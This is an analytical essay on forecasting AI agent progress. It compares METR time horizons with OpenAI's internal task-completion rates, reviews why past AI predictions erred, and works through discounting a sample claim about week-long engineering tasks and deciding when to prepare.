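An agent that fails more than half the time can still be very useful if its failures do little harm and are easy to spot. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, and most researchers regularly had at least four running at once. In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount in exchange for three months with the best agents. That choice was hypothetical, and METR's first trial is a good reason not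 to take people's estimates of AI's value literally. In interviews, the same researchers complained about the agents' poor judgement and about "AI slop".

### Naam's comparison

OpenAI's success rates are far lower than a reader of METR's chart would expect. GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of about a work week. If its success rate falls with task length as gradually as Claude Opus 4.6's did, it should finish a little over 80% of three-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents finished 46% of tasks about that long.

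The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam questioned forecasts of runaway AI progress in September, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). Two months later, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam converted the Epoch Capabilities Index scores of the models involved into METR time horizons at 80% success. These estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario was off by factors of 111 and 114.

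Naam's conversion gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available anywhere on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which puts those at about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

OpenAI's published rates roughly support the twelve-minute figure, though it sounds implausibly short. The next table gives the results of fitting the type of curve METR uses to each month's two success rates, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the geometric midpoint of each band.

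| Implied horizon at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

These estimates are crude, especially at 80%, where the curve extends far below the shortest task in the data. They support Naam's view that reliability has improved much more slowly than forecasters expected. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold over the same seven months, doubling about every five months, which isn't much slower than METR's 3.6 months. Naam's claim of very slow progress therefore depends heavily on the choice of 80%.

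One of Naam's three objections to the comparison is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may be the wrong measure to convert. Converting a blend of many benchmarks into hours of human work does add error, but the main result doesn't depend on that conversion. GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon on METR's tasks is probably four to eight hours, or 20 to 40 times as long as 12 minutes. The choice of model matters more. Comparing OpenAI's data with the best model from any company raises the ratio from 33 to 133. The fairer number is 33, which uses OpenAI's own model.

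Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, in which case data from those two companies would be a poor guide to the frontier. Anthropic's published figures don't show whether it is that far ahead. The Rundown AI reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises, which is easier than finishing it unaided. Some of the ratings also come from Claude itself. METR saw much more than Anthropic published, but Naam is right to complain that Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence.

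Still, a 33-fold difference between the companies is hard to believe. On Epoch AI's ordinary staff tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had the same average score. Anthropic may organise its agents better or have stronger unreleased models, but those advantages would have to be enormous to explain the gap. OpenAI's and Google's horizons are also close to each other, which would be surprising if each company's data mainly reflected its own quirks.

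The objection about impossible tasks is much more serious. Researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could deliver, because the data don't exist, the agent lacks permission, or the idea is wrong. If 15% of delegated tasks are like this, an agent has to finish 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On the curve for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes and the 94% horizon is about seven minutes, so impossible tasks could shorten a measured 80% horizon tenfold. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible, there would be no 80% horizon. This problem is less common in METR's tasks, since people have completed most of them.

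The 50% horizon is much less sensitive to impossible tasks. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the 50% horizon on the rest would be about 3.5 hours instead of 2.2. GPT-6 Astra's horizon on METR's tasks would still be about 11 times as long.

Some of that remaining gap probably comes from how each organisation counts human time. METR times people who have never seen the project. In its original time-horizon paper, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix problems in METR's own code. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who already knows the project, a task it counts as three hours might take METR's testers 15 hours or more, and most or all of the elevenfold gap could disappear.

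Naam's evidence strongly suggests that a company would be badly disappointed if it read "80% at six hours" on a chart and gave its agents six-hour research tasks, whatever the cause of the gap. But the internal figures don't show that METR mismeasured its own tasks, or that agents are improving 33 times more slowly than the chart indicates. To tell the explanations apart, OpenAI or Google would have to give a sample of the same delegated tasks to researchers who are new to the project, and report how long the researchers took and how often they failed.

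## Which errors recur, and why

The table sorts past predictions by forecaster and by target. "Too early" means forecasters expected something sooner than it happened, and "too late" means they expected it later. A dash means there are few or no scored predictions.

| Forecasters and period | Tests | Real work | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's founders, 1957–1970 | Too early, by 30 years for chess | Too early; machines still can't do every job | – |
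| DARPA, 1983 | Close for roads, 16 years too early for deserts | Too early for vehicles and cockpits, partly right for naval planning | – |
| Company leaders on driverless cars, 2012–2026 | – | Too early, usually by years | Too early |
| Company leaders on office agents, 2025 | – | About a year too early for programmers, more for others | Unclear |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2016 | About right | – | – |
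| AI researchers surveyed in 2022 | Too late | – | – |
| Contest forecasters and expert panels, 2022–2026 | Close or too late | – | Too late on revenue |
| People extending METR's long trend, 2025–2026 | Too late | – | – |
| Authors of *AI 2027*, 2025 | Too early at first | Slightly too early in 2025, perhaps too late on AI research in 2026 | Close on revenue |
| Forecasters in METR's 2025 trial | – | Too early | – |
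| Critics, 2018–2026 | – | Mostly right, but too late on driverless taxis | – |

Forecasters tend to be too early about machines working on their own in the real world, and close or too late about recent benchmarks. Epoch AI quotes a similar remark by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that models become impressive as fast as the optimists predict but useful only as fast as the pessimists predict.

The statement is generally true, but there are exceptions on both sides. Forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. In her forecasts for 2025, Ajeya Cotra overestimated nearly every benchmark and badly underestimated revenue, which she called "the reverse of the conventional wisdom" in Planned Obsolescence. Rodney Brooks predicted that driverless taxis would arrive about eight years later than they did. The statement also applies only to recent predictions, because AI's founders expected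 success even at chess decades too early.

Revenue may be less of an exception than it looks. Customers pay for chatbots and for agents that a person has to supervise, so revenue can grow faster than forecast even if agents still can't work alone.

A bigger problem is that company leaders made most of the predictions about real work, while people in surveys and contests made most of those about benchmarks. The pattern might come from who was predicting rather than what they predicted. METR's trial is the best evidence that what is being predicted matters, because economists with no AI product to sell also greatly overestimated how much AI would help, but it was a single trial with 16 developers.

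### Causes with direct evidence

**Outdated baselines.** A forecaster who applies a sensible growth rate to an old figure will forecast too low if the quantity is growing fast. Cotra believes she did this in her revenue forecast when she multiplied the survey's outdated starting figure. The corrected figure would have raised her forecast from $17 billion to about $24 billion and roughly halved her error.

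The AI Digest survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and OpenAI announced o3 during that time, so forecasts from before and after the announcement can also be compared (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). On FrontierMath, where o3 sharply raised the best score, the median forecast was too low before the announcement and too high afterwards. Different people answered before and after, so this wasn't a true experiment, but the most likely reason for the change is that later forecasters started from a higher score.

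Baselines don't explain every forecasting error. Some respondents saw an outdated figure for SWE-bench Verified, but the median forecast was still too high. Others seem to have ignored the information they had. The survey gave a maximum score for each RE-Bench problem, and these maximums average 1.82, but a few people forecast a higher average score.

Claude Shannon described a related mistake in 1963, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes. He wrote that people extend the past in a straight line although technology tends to grow exponentially, so their prophecies are often "far too conservative". This doesn't fit the revenue forecasts, since many respondents assumed exponential growth but chose too low a rate.

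**Milestones that are easy to specify.** Specifying a milestone precisely makes it easier both to score and to train a model for, so scored milestones may be easier for AI than other work that sounds equally hard. Cotra acknowledged this about her own milestones for 2026 in Planned Obsolescence (2026), and said that people she respected had told her in January that her forecasts were probably too bullish.

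Agents can complete much longer tasks when the results are easy to check or the task is precisely specified. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) tentatively put the 50% time horizon at a month or more on software tasks that were especially easy to check. That is at least 14 times METR's estimate for the best public model at the time. Cotra thought that agents' time horizon had passed 100 hours on extremely well-specified tasks, such as writing a C compiler, and noted that most of METR's tasks are less precisely specified.

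Of the causes discussed here, only how precisely a task is specified could explain both halves of the pattern. AI systems solve benchmarks sooner than people expect, and anyone who takes benchmarks as a guide to whole jobs then expects AI to do those jobs sooner than it can. The difference in performance between precisely and loosely specified tasks is well established, but its effect on forecasts is an inference, and some cases contradict it. Simon and Newell's chess prediction was 30 years too early, even though chess has perfectly clear rules. Forecasters also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, which is precisely specified too.

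**Selective memory.** Forecasters can't learn from failures they don't recognise. In 1999, the futurist Ray Kurzweil published a book with predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues divided these into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to judge them, accepting anything that had come true by 2011. Of the volunteers' 531 verdicts, 42% were "true" or "weakly true", which Armstrong and colleagues considered impressive for such specific predictions. But an assessment that Kurzweil commissioned rated 102 of 108 predictions (94%) correct, and a forecaster who believes that score has little reason to change his methods.

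The public makes the opposite mistake and remembers bold predictions that failed. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would do little military problem-solving before 1980. He expected people and computers to work as partners until then, and wrote that this period might last "10 or 500" years. His paper was widely read, but people usually quote Herbert Simon's twenty-year prediction from the same year.

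Forgetting explains the errors of the field as a whole less well, since most AI researchers learned from the early failures. Selective memory has probably distorted the reputation of AI forecasting more than the forecasts themselves.

### Causes that fit but remain unproven

The **first-step fallacy** is the mistake of treating an early success as the start of a continuous path to the final goal, when the methods that produced it may not be able to reach that goal. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took the term from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel.

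According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, the first AI researchers believed that a machine that mastered chess would have reached the core of human thought. The computer scientist Danny Hillis found MIT's AI laboratory in "explosive growth" in 1974. A few years later the problems looked much harder, because methods that worked in simple demonstrations failed on larger problems. DARPA's land vehicle had the same trouble when it left its test track.

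But early progress does sometimes continue. Language models went from two-second tasks to tasks of about a work week in under eight years, and anyone who had expected the early models to lead nowhere would have been badly wrong. Dreyfus made this kind of mistake. His 1965 critique was largely right about the AI of the time, but as Armstrong and colleagues point out, it also suggested that "the boundary may be near" for digital computers. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked him for arguing that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong, which robots have done since the 1980s.

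It is a fallacy to treat one success as proof that the next will follow. But knowing this doesn't help a forecaster identify which successes will lead further, so the fallacy is much more useful for explaining old failures than for predicting new ones.

The **planning fallacy** is people's tendency to expect their own projects to go to plan even when they know that similar projects ran late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students who had nearly finished their theses when they would submit them. Excluding four who still hadn't finished two semesters after the survey, the students predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. They also gave a date assuming everything went as badly as possible, and just over half missed even that date.

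In another of the five studies, the optimism disappeared when participants had to connect their past experience with the new prediction, which suggests that people normally set that experience aside. Buehler and colleagues also found that people blamed earlier delays on outside, temporary causes. Elon Musk's dates for self-driving cars and his warnings about regulators fit this pattern well.

The planning fallacy doesn't explain most other AI forecasters' errors well. In the last of the five studies, observers predicted when somebody else would finish, and they overestimated the time. Survey respondents and contest forecasters are mostly observers of other people's projects, so their predictions should tend to be too late. That matches the 2022 survey but not METR's trial, in which outside economists were more optimistic than the developers. Nor does it match DARPA, where the manager made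 the researchers' schedule more ambitious. Neither case is a clean test, because METR asked about time saved and DARPA's manager wanted demanding targets. Psychologists also disagree about how general the fallacy is. *Self-regulation of time* notes that studies differ on whether people underestimate or overestimate how long tasks take.

**Incentives to promise.** Optimistic predictions can bring in money, and researchers have sometimes admitted it. Patrick Winston of MIT told *Fortune* in 1982 that when AI funding was hard to get, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Indirect evidence also comes from a psychology experiment in which people who made their predictions anonymously showed no optimism, according to a Wikipedia account quoted in a reader's comment on LessWrong's *Planning fallacy*. If that account is accurate, some planning optimism is an attempt to impress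 others, and incentives would explain Musk's record at least as well as the planning fallacy does.

Incentives can't fully explain overoptimistic predictions. Waymo had plenty to gain from exaggeration but mostly kept its promises, and the economists in METR's trial overestimated AI even though they gained nothing from doing so. Distinguishing sincere overconfidence from salesmanship would require comparing the dates executives gave in public with the dates they gave in private at the same time.

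**Overreaction to the latest data.** If a forecaster uses news well, nobody should be able to guess whether their next change to a probability will be up or down. Frequent reversals suggest overreaction, while a long run of changes in one direction suggests underreaction.

Daniel Kokotajlo had already moved his dates later when eWeek published *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* in January 2026. Within three months the AI Futures Project had moved them earlier, and they moved earlier again in August. One reversal and one further change in the same direction are too little evidence of either overreaction or underreaction. Ryan Greenblatt is a better example of overreaction, because he cut his forecast after GPT-5 and growth soon exceeded the new one.

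A large revision based on little evidence can look like an overreaction and still be correct, and only later results show whether it was. In March, Cotra more than quadrupled her time-horizon forecast after a single, very uncertain estimate, though she had also checked which long tasks the model could solve. The new forecast has turned out much better than the old one. In response to the same news, she kept her estimate of the chance that AI research would be fully automated in 2026 at around 10%.

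### Whether people predict AI within their own lifetimes

Kevin Kelly's *The Maes-Garreau Point*, published on The Technium, proposed a more personal bias, that people tend to predict advances within their own lifetimes. The name comes from Pattie Maes, who worked on early software agents, and the journalist Joel Garreau. In a 1993 talk, Maes compared the dates by which people expected to copy their minds into computers with the years in which they would turn 70. The two matched closely, but she didn't keep the data. Kelly then collected predictions of superhuman AI and found that about half fell within the predictor's lifetime, assuming everyone lived to 100. This is weak support, because the other half fell later and few people live to 100.

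Larger collections of predictions about human-level AI count against the claim that people expect it to arrive near the end of their own lives. Armstrong and Sotala found that 22% of predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, which is close to what chance would produce. If the gaps between predicted arrival and expected death were spread evenly over 50 years, about 20% would fall in that ten-year window. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* compared predictors' ages with how long they expected to wait. If the claim were true, a 30-year-old would predict a much longer wait than a 70-year-old, so the correlation would be strongly negative. It was −0.017, which is practically zero.

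AI Impacts suggests that the claim may still hold for predictions about copying minds, because that technology would save the predictor from death more directly. The absence of an effect for human-level AI is also some evidence against wishful thinking in general, though people could wish for AI soon for reasons unrelated to their own death.

A forecaster's lifespan can also affect predictions for practical reasons. Brooks (2018) ended his predictions at 2050 because he would be 95 by then and probably too exhausted to argue about them.

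### Why there are fewer independent cases than there seem to be

Many of the predictions come from the same people. The correction that Sotala accepted in 2016 names five people who each appear at least twice among the 95 dated predictions. Musk's 32 statements about self-driving cars test his forecasting thoroughly, but he is only one company leader. The recent forecasts also overlap. Eli Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027*, and AI Futures Project reports that he also chose the scoring method for the 2025 survey and decided how its questions resolved. Cotra works at METR, and her forecasts, Greenblatt's and *AI 2027* all used METR's measurements.

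Forecasts by unconnected people can also fail together. Survey respondents, superforecasters and people extending METR's long trend were all too late after 2022, largely because language models improved faster than expected. If n forecast errors each have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is only as informative as this many independent errors:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.6 between them, five benchmark forecasts provide about as much evidence as 1.5 independent ones, and twenty provide only about as much as 1.6. Adding more benchmarks therefore provides very little extra evidence about whether forecasters' predicted dates will again be too late.

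AI Impacts thinks predictions made before 1980 probably gave dates that were too early compared with later predictions, but its collection has only six from that period.

The evidence covers about four episodes: the founders' optimism, the military and commercial projects of the 1980s, driverless cars, and agents built on language models. In the first three, people mostly predicted too early that machines would work on their own. In the fourth, they have often predicted progress on tests too late, and the dates for the biggest predictions about real work haven't arrived. Four cases are too few to tell whether language models are different or whether forecasters had become more cautious after the earlier failures.

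## How to discount a new claim about agents

There have been only about four independent episodes, too few to establish a standard discount for new claims about agents. A reader can still work out what a claim requires and compare that with what people have measured. An example is the claim "by December 2027 agents will do a week's engineering unaided", which is invented but resembles many real ones.

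### Rewriting the claim

Almost every word in the claim needs defining. "Engineering" presumably means software engineering. "Unaided" can mean that nobody helps between the assignment and the finished work. "A week" is harder to define, because a task that takes a newcomer a week may take an experienced member of the team a day. "Will do" leaves open how often agents must succeed, who judges the work, and whether companies must actually use agents for it or agents need only be capable of it.

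Muehlhauser notes that a vague forecast can still be settled if every reasonable reading gives the same answer. Here the readings differ. On METR's well-specified tasks, GPT-6 Astra reached a 50% time horizon of about a work week in September 2026, so on the easiest reading the claim came true 15 months early. But in November, Hong found that no model met the standard for employees on Epoch AI's ordinary staff tasks.

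A forecaster therefore has to split the claim into one about benchmarks and one about workplaces. The benchmark version could read, "By 31 December 2027, METR will publish an 80% time horizon of at least 40 hours for some model." The workplace version could read, "By the same date, engineers at a named company will have given agents 100 week-long tasks and accepted the results of at least 80, without anyone intervening in the work." The second version requires people to decide what counts as acceptable. Muehlhauser also describes this solution, in which the forecaster writes down a loosely worded forecast and agrees in advance on who will judge it. It works for almost any claim but can be very expensive.

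The claim also needs a probability, since words such as "likely" mean different things to different people. Muehlhauser gives a possible example from 1961, when President Kennedy asked the military to assess a planned invasion of Cuba. The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave it a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote those words later said he had meant odds of three to one against.

### Starting from the measured trend

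The best starting point is the latest measurement. For METR's tasks, that is GPT-6 Astra's horizon of roughly 40 hours in September 2026. Faisal reports that most of the human times for METR's newest tasks are estimates, which is one reason this figure is uncertain. But even the 2.3-fold error that ErnestScribbler allowed for is only 1.2 doublings, or four to eight months of growth, so it matters less than the choice of growth rate.

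For the growth rate, a range of 3.6 to 7 months per doubling covers METR's newest estimate and its longest trend. There is a good case for leaning towards the fast end, because estimated doubling times have been getting shorter. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, and METR's newest estimate of 3.6 months is about 110 days.

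The fast rate may not apply outside software. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It found no acceleration on a fourth, which tested models without external tools, but it had only about a year of earlier data to compare against.

Counting doublings also assumes that each one is about as hard as the last. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI has units of constant size, as a thermometer does. A small rise in a benchmark score can reflect a huge gain in ability, or the reverse. This is a good reason to distrust precise dates. But the trend has predicted later measurements fairly well over short periods, and a forecaster who drops it needs another method.

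### Converting to the reliability needed

A company that gives an agent a week of work will usually want a better than even chance that the agent finishes it. On METR's tasks, 80% horizons have been five to ten times shorter than 50% horizons. Dividing by seven, a reasonable middle value, puts GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon at a little under six hours.

Horizons have to double log₂(gap) times to close a gap, so a sevenfold gap takes log₂ 7, or 2.8, doublings. The table starts from September 2026 and also includes a 33-fold gap between benchmark tasks and ordinary company work, which takes another five doublings.

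| Version of the claim | Doublings added | Total doublings | Date at 3.6 months each | Date at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-specified week of work, 50% success | 0 | 0 | September 2026 | September 2026 |
| Well-specified week of work, 80% success | 2.8 | 2.8 | July 2027 | May 2028 |
| Week of ordinary company work, 80% success | 5.0 | 7.8 | January 2029 | April 2031 |

Another way to test the claim is to work out how fast horizons would have to double for it to come true on time. Fitting 2.8 doublings into the 15 months between September 2026 and December 2027 requires a doubling at least every 5.4 months. Horizons have recently been doubling that fast, so the benchmark version is perhaps 75% likely to come true. The workplace version needs a doubling every 1.9 months, much faster than any rate METR has published.

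Requiring higher reliability moves the date back further. If the curve keeps its shape, the 95% horizon is about 60 times shorter than the 50% horizon, and going from 80% to 95% success takes about three more doublings, or 11 to 22 months. METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend to those at lower reliability.

### Adjusting for messy work

The 33-fold gap, Naam's estimate for research tasks inside OpenAI, is the least certain factor in the calculation. Unwritten context and impossible requests may already account for part of the gap, so discounting for them separately could count them twice.

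The table also holds the gap constant. METR's follow-up work on other fields found horizons growing at similar exponential rates from different starting levels, which supports a constant gap. Naam argues that the gap is widening, and Faisal reports that it has roughly tripled since June. The gap could also narrow, since companies are still learning which tasks to delegate and how to describe them.

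The choice of success rate alone can move a forecast by twelve years. The success rates OpenAI published imply that the 80% horizon on delegated tasks rose only from 13 to 16 minutes between March and October 2026. At that rate, each doubling takes almost two years, and the horizon would reach 40 hours around 2040. The same data imply that the 50% horizon is about 2.2 hours and doubles every five months, so it would reach 40 hours in mid-2028. Each trend rests on only two data points, so neither is a reliable forecast.

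If the true gap were threefold, the workplace version would need 4.4 doublings instead of 7.8 and would come true between January 2028 and spring 2029. No plausible error in the starting horizon would move the date that far. The doubling time is the next largest source of uncertainty, because a doubling time of 7 months rather than 3.6 adds more than two years over 7.8 doublings.

### Adding time for adoption

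A claim about what agents could do needs no extra time added for adoption. If the claim is that agents will routinely do this work across the software industry, some delay is nearly certain, but there is little evidence about how long it will be.

OpenAI's researchers went from modest to heavy use of coding agents in about eight months. Four years after ChatGPT's release, only a little over 60% of US computing and publishing firms were using AI at all. As a rough estimate, adding less than a year for leading AI companies and up to four years for most software firms would be consistent with both cases. Routine use would then begin at the leading companies in 2029 at the earliest, and might not reach most software firms until 2035.

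These estimated delays may be too long, since firms don't wait for agents to become fully reliable before buying them. A firm that already supervises agents closely will have done the security reviews and set up the tools by the time less supervision is needed. But the delay could be longer than four years in industries where a mistake is dangerous or where someone has to sign for the work.

### Weighing the source's record

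Muehlhauser writes that many of his colleagues know it is often best to start a forecast from an available base rate (how often similar things have happened before), but that the questions they face rarely have a clear one. For the workplace version, the closest past cases are probably promises about machines working alone outside a laboratory. Sergey Brin's promise about driverless cars had a pace ratio of about 0.6, and Elon Musk's from 2015 was below 0.3. If the 13 months from now to the deadline stretched by the same proportions, the work would arrive between late 2028 and mid-2030.

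This agrees fairly well with the trend calculation, which used different evidence. That is mildly reassuring but shouldn't count for much, because someone else could reasonably choose a different class of cases. Forecasts of benchmark scores since 2022 have mostly been close or have predicted the scores later than they arrived, and a reader who chose those forecasts would barely lengthen the predicted wait.

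Averaging several methods usually helps. In the persuasion tournament of 2022, the median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. One simple way to combine different assumptions about the gap is to weight each by how plausible it seems:

| What happens to the gap | Weight | Chance the workplace version comes true on time | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| It shrinks to about threefold | 25% | 40% | 10% |
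| It stays near 33-fold | 50% | 5% | 2.5% |
| It widens | 25% | Almost none | 0% |

The total is 12.5%. The weights are guesses, but anyone who disagrees with them can change them and recalculate the total. For example, doubling the weight on a shrinking gap and halving the weight on a constant one gives about 21%.

It makes sense to consider who made the claim only after setting this starting estimate. The adjustment depends on how much more often the source makes such claims when they are true than when they are false. If a company leader announces ambitious dates equally often in both cases, the announcement is no evidence and the estimate stays at one in eight. Musk's dates for self-driving Teslas are close to this. If a source with a better record makes such claims twice as often when they are true, the odds double from 1:7 to 2:7, and the probability rises to 22%.

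Even a good track record adds little if the source has only extended METR's chart, because the calculation already includes that chart. A claim deserves more weight when the source has information others don't, such as the results of an unreleased model, and has reported such information honestly before.

### Stating a range and what would change it

For the workplace version, a reasonable summary is one chance in eight by December 2027, an even chance by about 2030, and one chance in four that it takes until after 2033 or never happens. The range has to be wide because there is little research on forecasts that look this far ahead. Philip Tetlock's large study of expert forecasts is among the best evidence, but according to Muehlhauser, most of the forecasts it counted as "long-term" looked only three to five years ahead. Their accuracy fell towards chance with time, though by less than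 Muehlhauser had expected from how people cite the study.

A forecaster should decide in advance which results would change the estimate, since it is easy to explain away a surprise afterwards. OpenAI's next internal figures would be the most useful. If the gap holds steady, the 80% horizon on delegated tasks should grow from 16 minutes in October to between about 30 and 50 minutes by April 2027. If the horizon is still under 20 minutes then, the gap is probably widening and the dates should move later. If it is well over an hour, the gap is closing, and one in eight is too low. A change in what researchers delegate could also produce either result, so OpenAI would need to describe the tasks along with the figures.

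New benchmark results should move the workplace estimate much less. If METR reported a 100-hour horizon at 50% success in January, the benchmark version of the claim would become very likely, but the result would provide almost no evidence about the gap between benchmark and workplace performance. The judgement tasks in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues are more relevant. If METR's staff started using evaluations designed by models, that would be a better sign for messy work than another doubling of the horizon on well-specified tasks.

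### Why a flat discount fails

Applying one rule to every claim, such as doubling the predicted wait, would be much quicker. Three forecasts of AI time horizons show the effect of such a rule.

The first prediction was too early. A reader commenting on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) points out that one curve in an *AI 2027* graph reached an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. The best published figure was still about three hours in May 2026, and GPT-6 Astra probably passed four hours in September.

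The second, which was too late, is Cotra's median forecast from January 2026 of a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of that year.

The third forecast, about what models can do without writing out their reasoning before they answer, was also too late. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* compares the model's result with that forecast, which was based on data up to April 2026. The median forecast was that no-CoT time horizons could pass seven minutes by 2028, and it estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is between eight minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Even eight minutes would pass the 2028 figure more than a year early.

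| Forecast | Predicted wait | Actual wait | Wait after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* graph: four hours at 80% | 9 months | 13 to 17 months | 18 months |
| Cotra: 24 hours at 50% | 11.5 months | 8 months at most | 23 months |
| Seven minutes without written reasoning | About 20 months | About 5 months | About 40 months |

Doubling the wait improves the first forecast, which was too early, but makes the other two, which were too late, far worse. Cotra's date would move to December 2027, at least 15 months after the event. Halving every wait would have the opposite effect.

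Separate discounts for benchmarks and real work wouldn't solve this either, because all three forecasts were about benchmark tasks. Comparing each forecast with the measured trend works better. It would have exposed the error in *AI 2027* immediately, because theαυτό curve needed the 80% horizon to double about every 2.3 months during 2025, when even METR's fast estimate was four months. Cotra's median implied a doubling every 5.8 months, and the comparison would have exposed that error two weeks after she published it, when METR reported 4.3 months for models released since 2023.

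### Discounting a true warning

Someone who discounts every claim heavily will seldom be fooled by hype but will sometimes ignore a correct warning. The workplace version could come true on time, even with the full 33-fold gap, if horizons doubled every 1.9 months. METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. If the 3.6-month doubling time shortened by the same factor, it would be 1.9 months.

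There are good reasons not to expect this. The 3.6-month figure comes from recent models and may already include some of the acceleration. The finding also concerns only one company, and *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about the cause. But giving this path no chance would be overconfident.

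Earlier false alarms are a poor reason to dismiss a new claim about agents. If a quantity is rising steadily towards some level, people who predict too early that it will get there will be wrong repeatedly until it does. Their mistakes about timing don't show that the level is out of reach.

### Preparing for a date without expecting it

The probability needed to justify an action depends on what each mistake would cost. Preparing makes sense when

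p × L > C

where p is the probability that the claim comes true, C is the cost of preparing, and L is the loss that preparing would prevent.

Suppose a bank would need £1 million and a year to build checks for software that agents write alone. If such agents arrived before the checks were ready, flawed code would cost the bank £15 million. The bank should prepare if the probability of that happening is above 1 in 15, or about 7%. If the probability is 1 in 8, the expected loss is nearly £1.9 million, so the bank should start now, even though it believes the agents will probably not arrive until about 2030.

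The same estimate is too low to justify some other plans. Suppose a software firm wants to stop hiring junior engineers because it believes agents will replace them by December 2027. If it is right, it saves £3 million, and if it is wrong, the staff shortage costs it £10 million. The firm would need to be at least 77% sure for the plan to be worthwhile, since 10/(10 + 3) is 0.77. The bank and the firm can therefore agree about agents and still be right to make opposite decisions.

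A planner who acts at 7% should expect most of the preparations to turn out unnecessary, possibly 14 out of 15. Preparing is still reasonable, just as buying fire insurance is reasonable in a year without a fire. It becomes wasteful if the preparations go out of date and the bank has to pay for them again every year. The formula is also easy to abuse, because a large enough imagined loss can justify almost any expense. The planner should therefore estimate the probability and the loss separately, preferably with different people, and check whether the decision would stay the same with a smaller figure for each.

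The bank can wait only so long for better evidence. OpenAI's figures for next spring might settle whether the gap is closing, but a year-long project that starts in May won't be finished by December 2027. The bank could begin with the parts that take longest, such as hiring security staff, and delay buying the expensive software until the spring results are in. If the gap is widening, it can skip the software and keep the staff.
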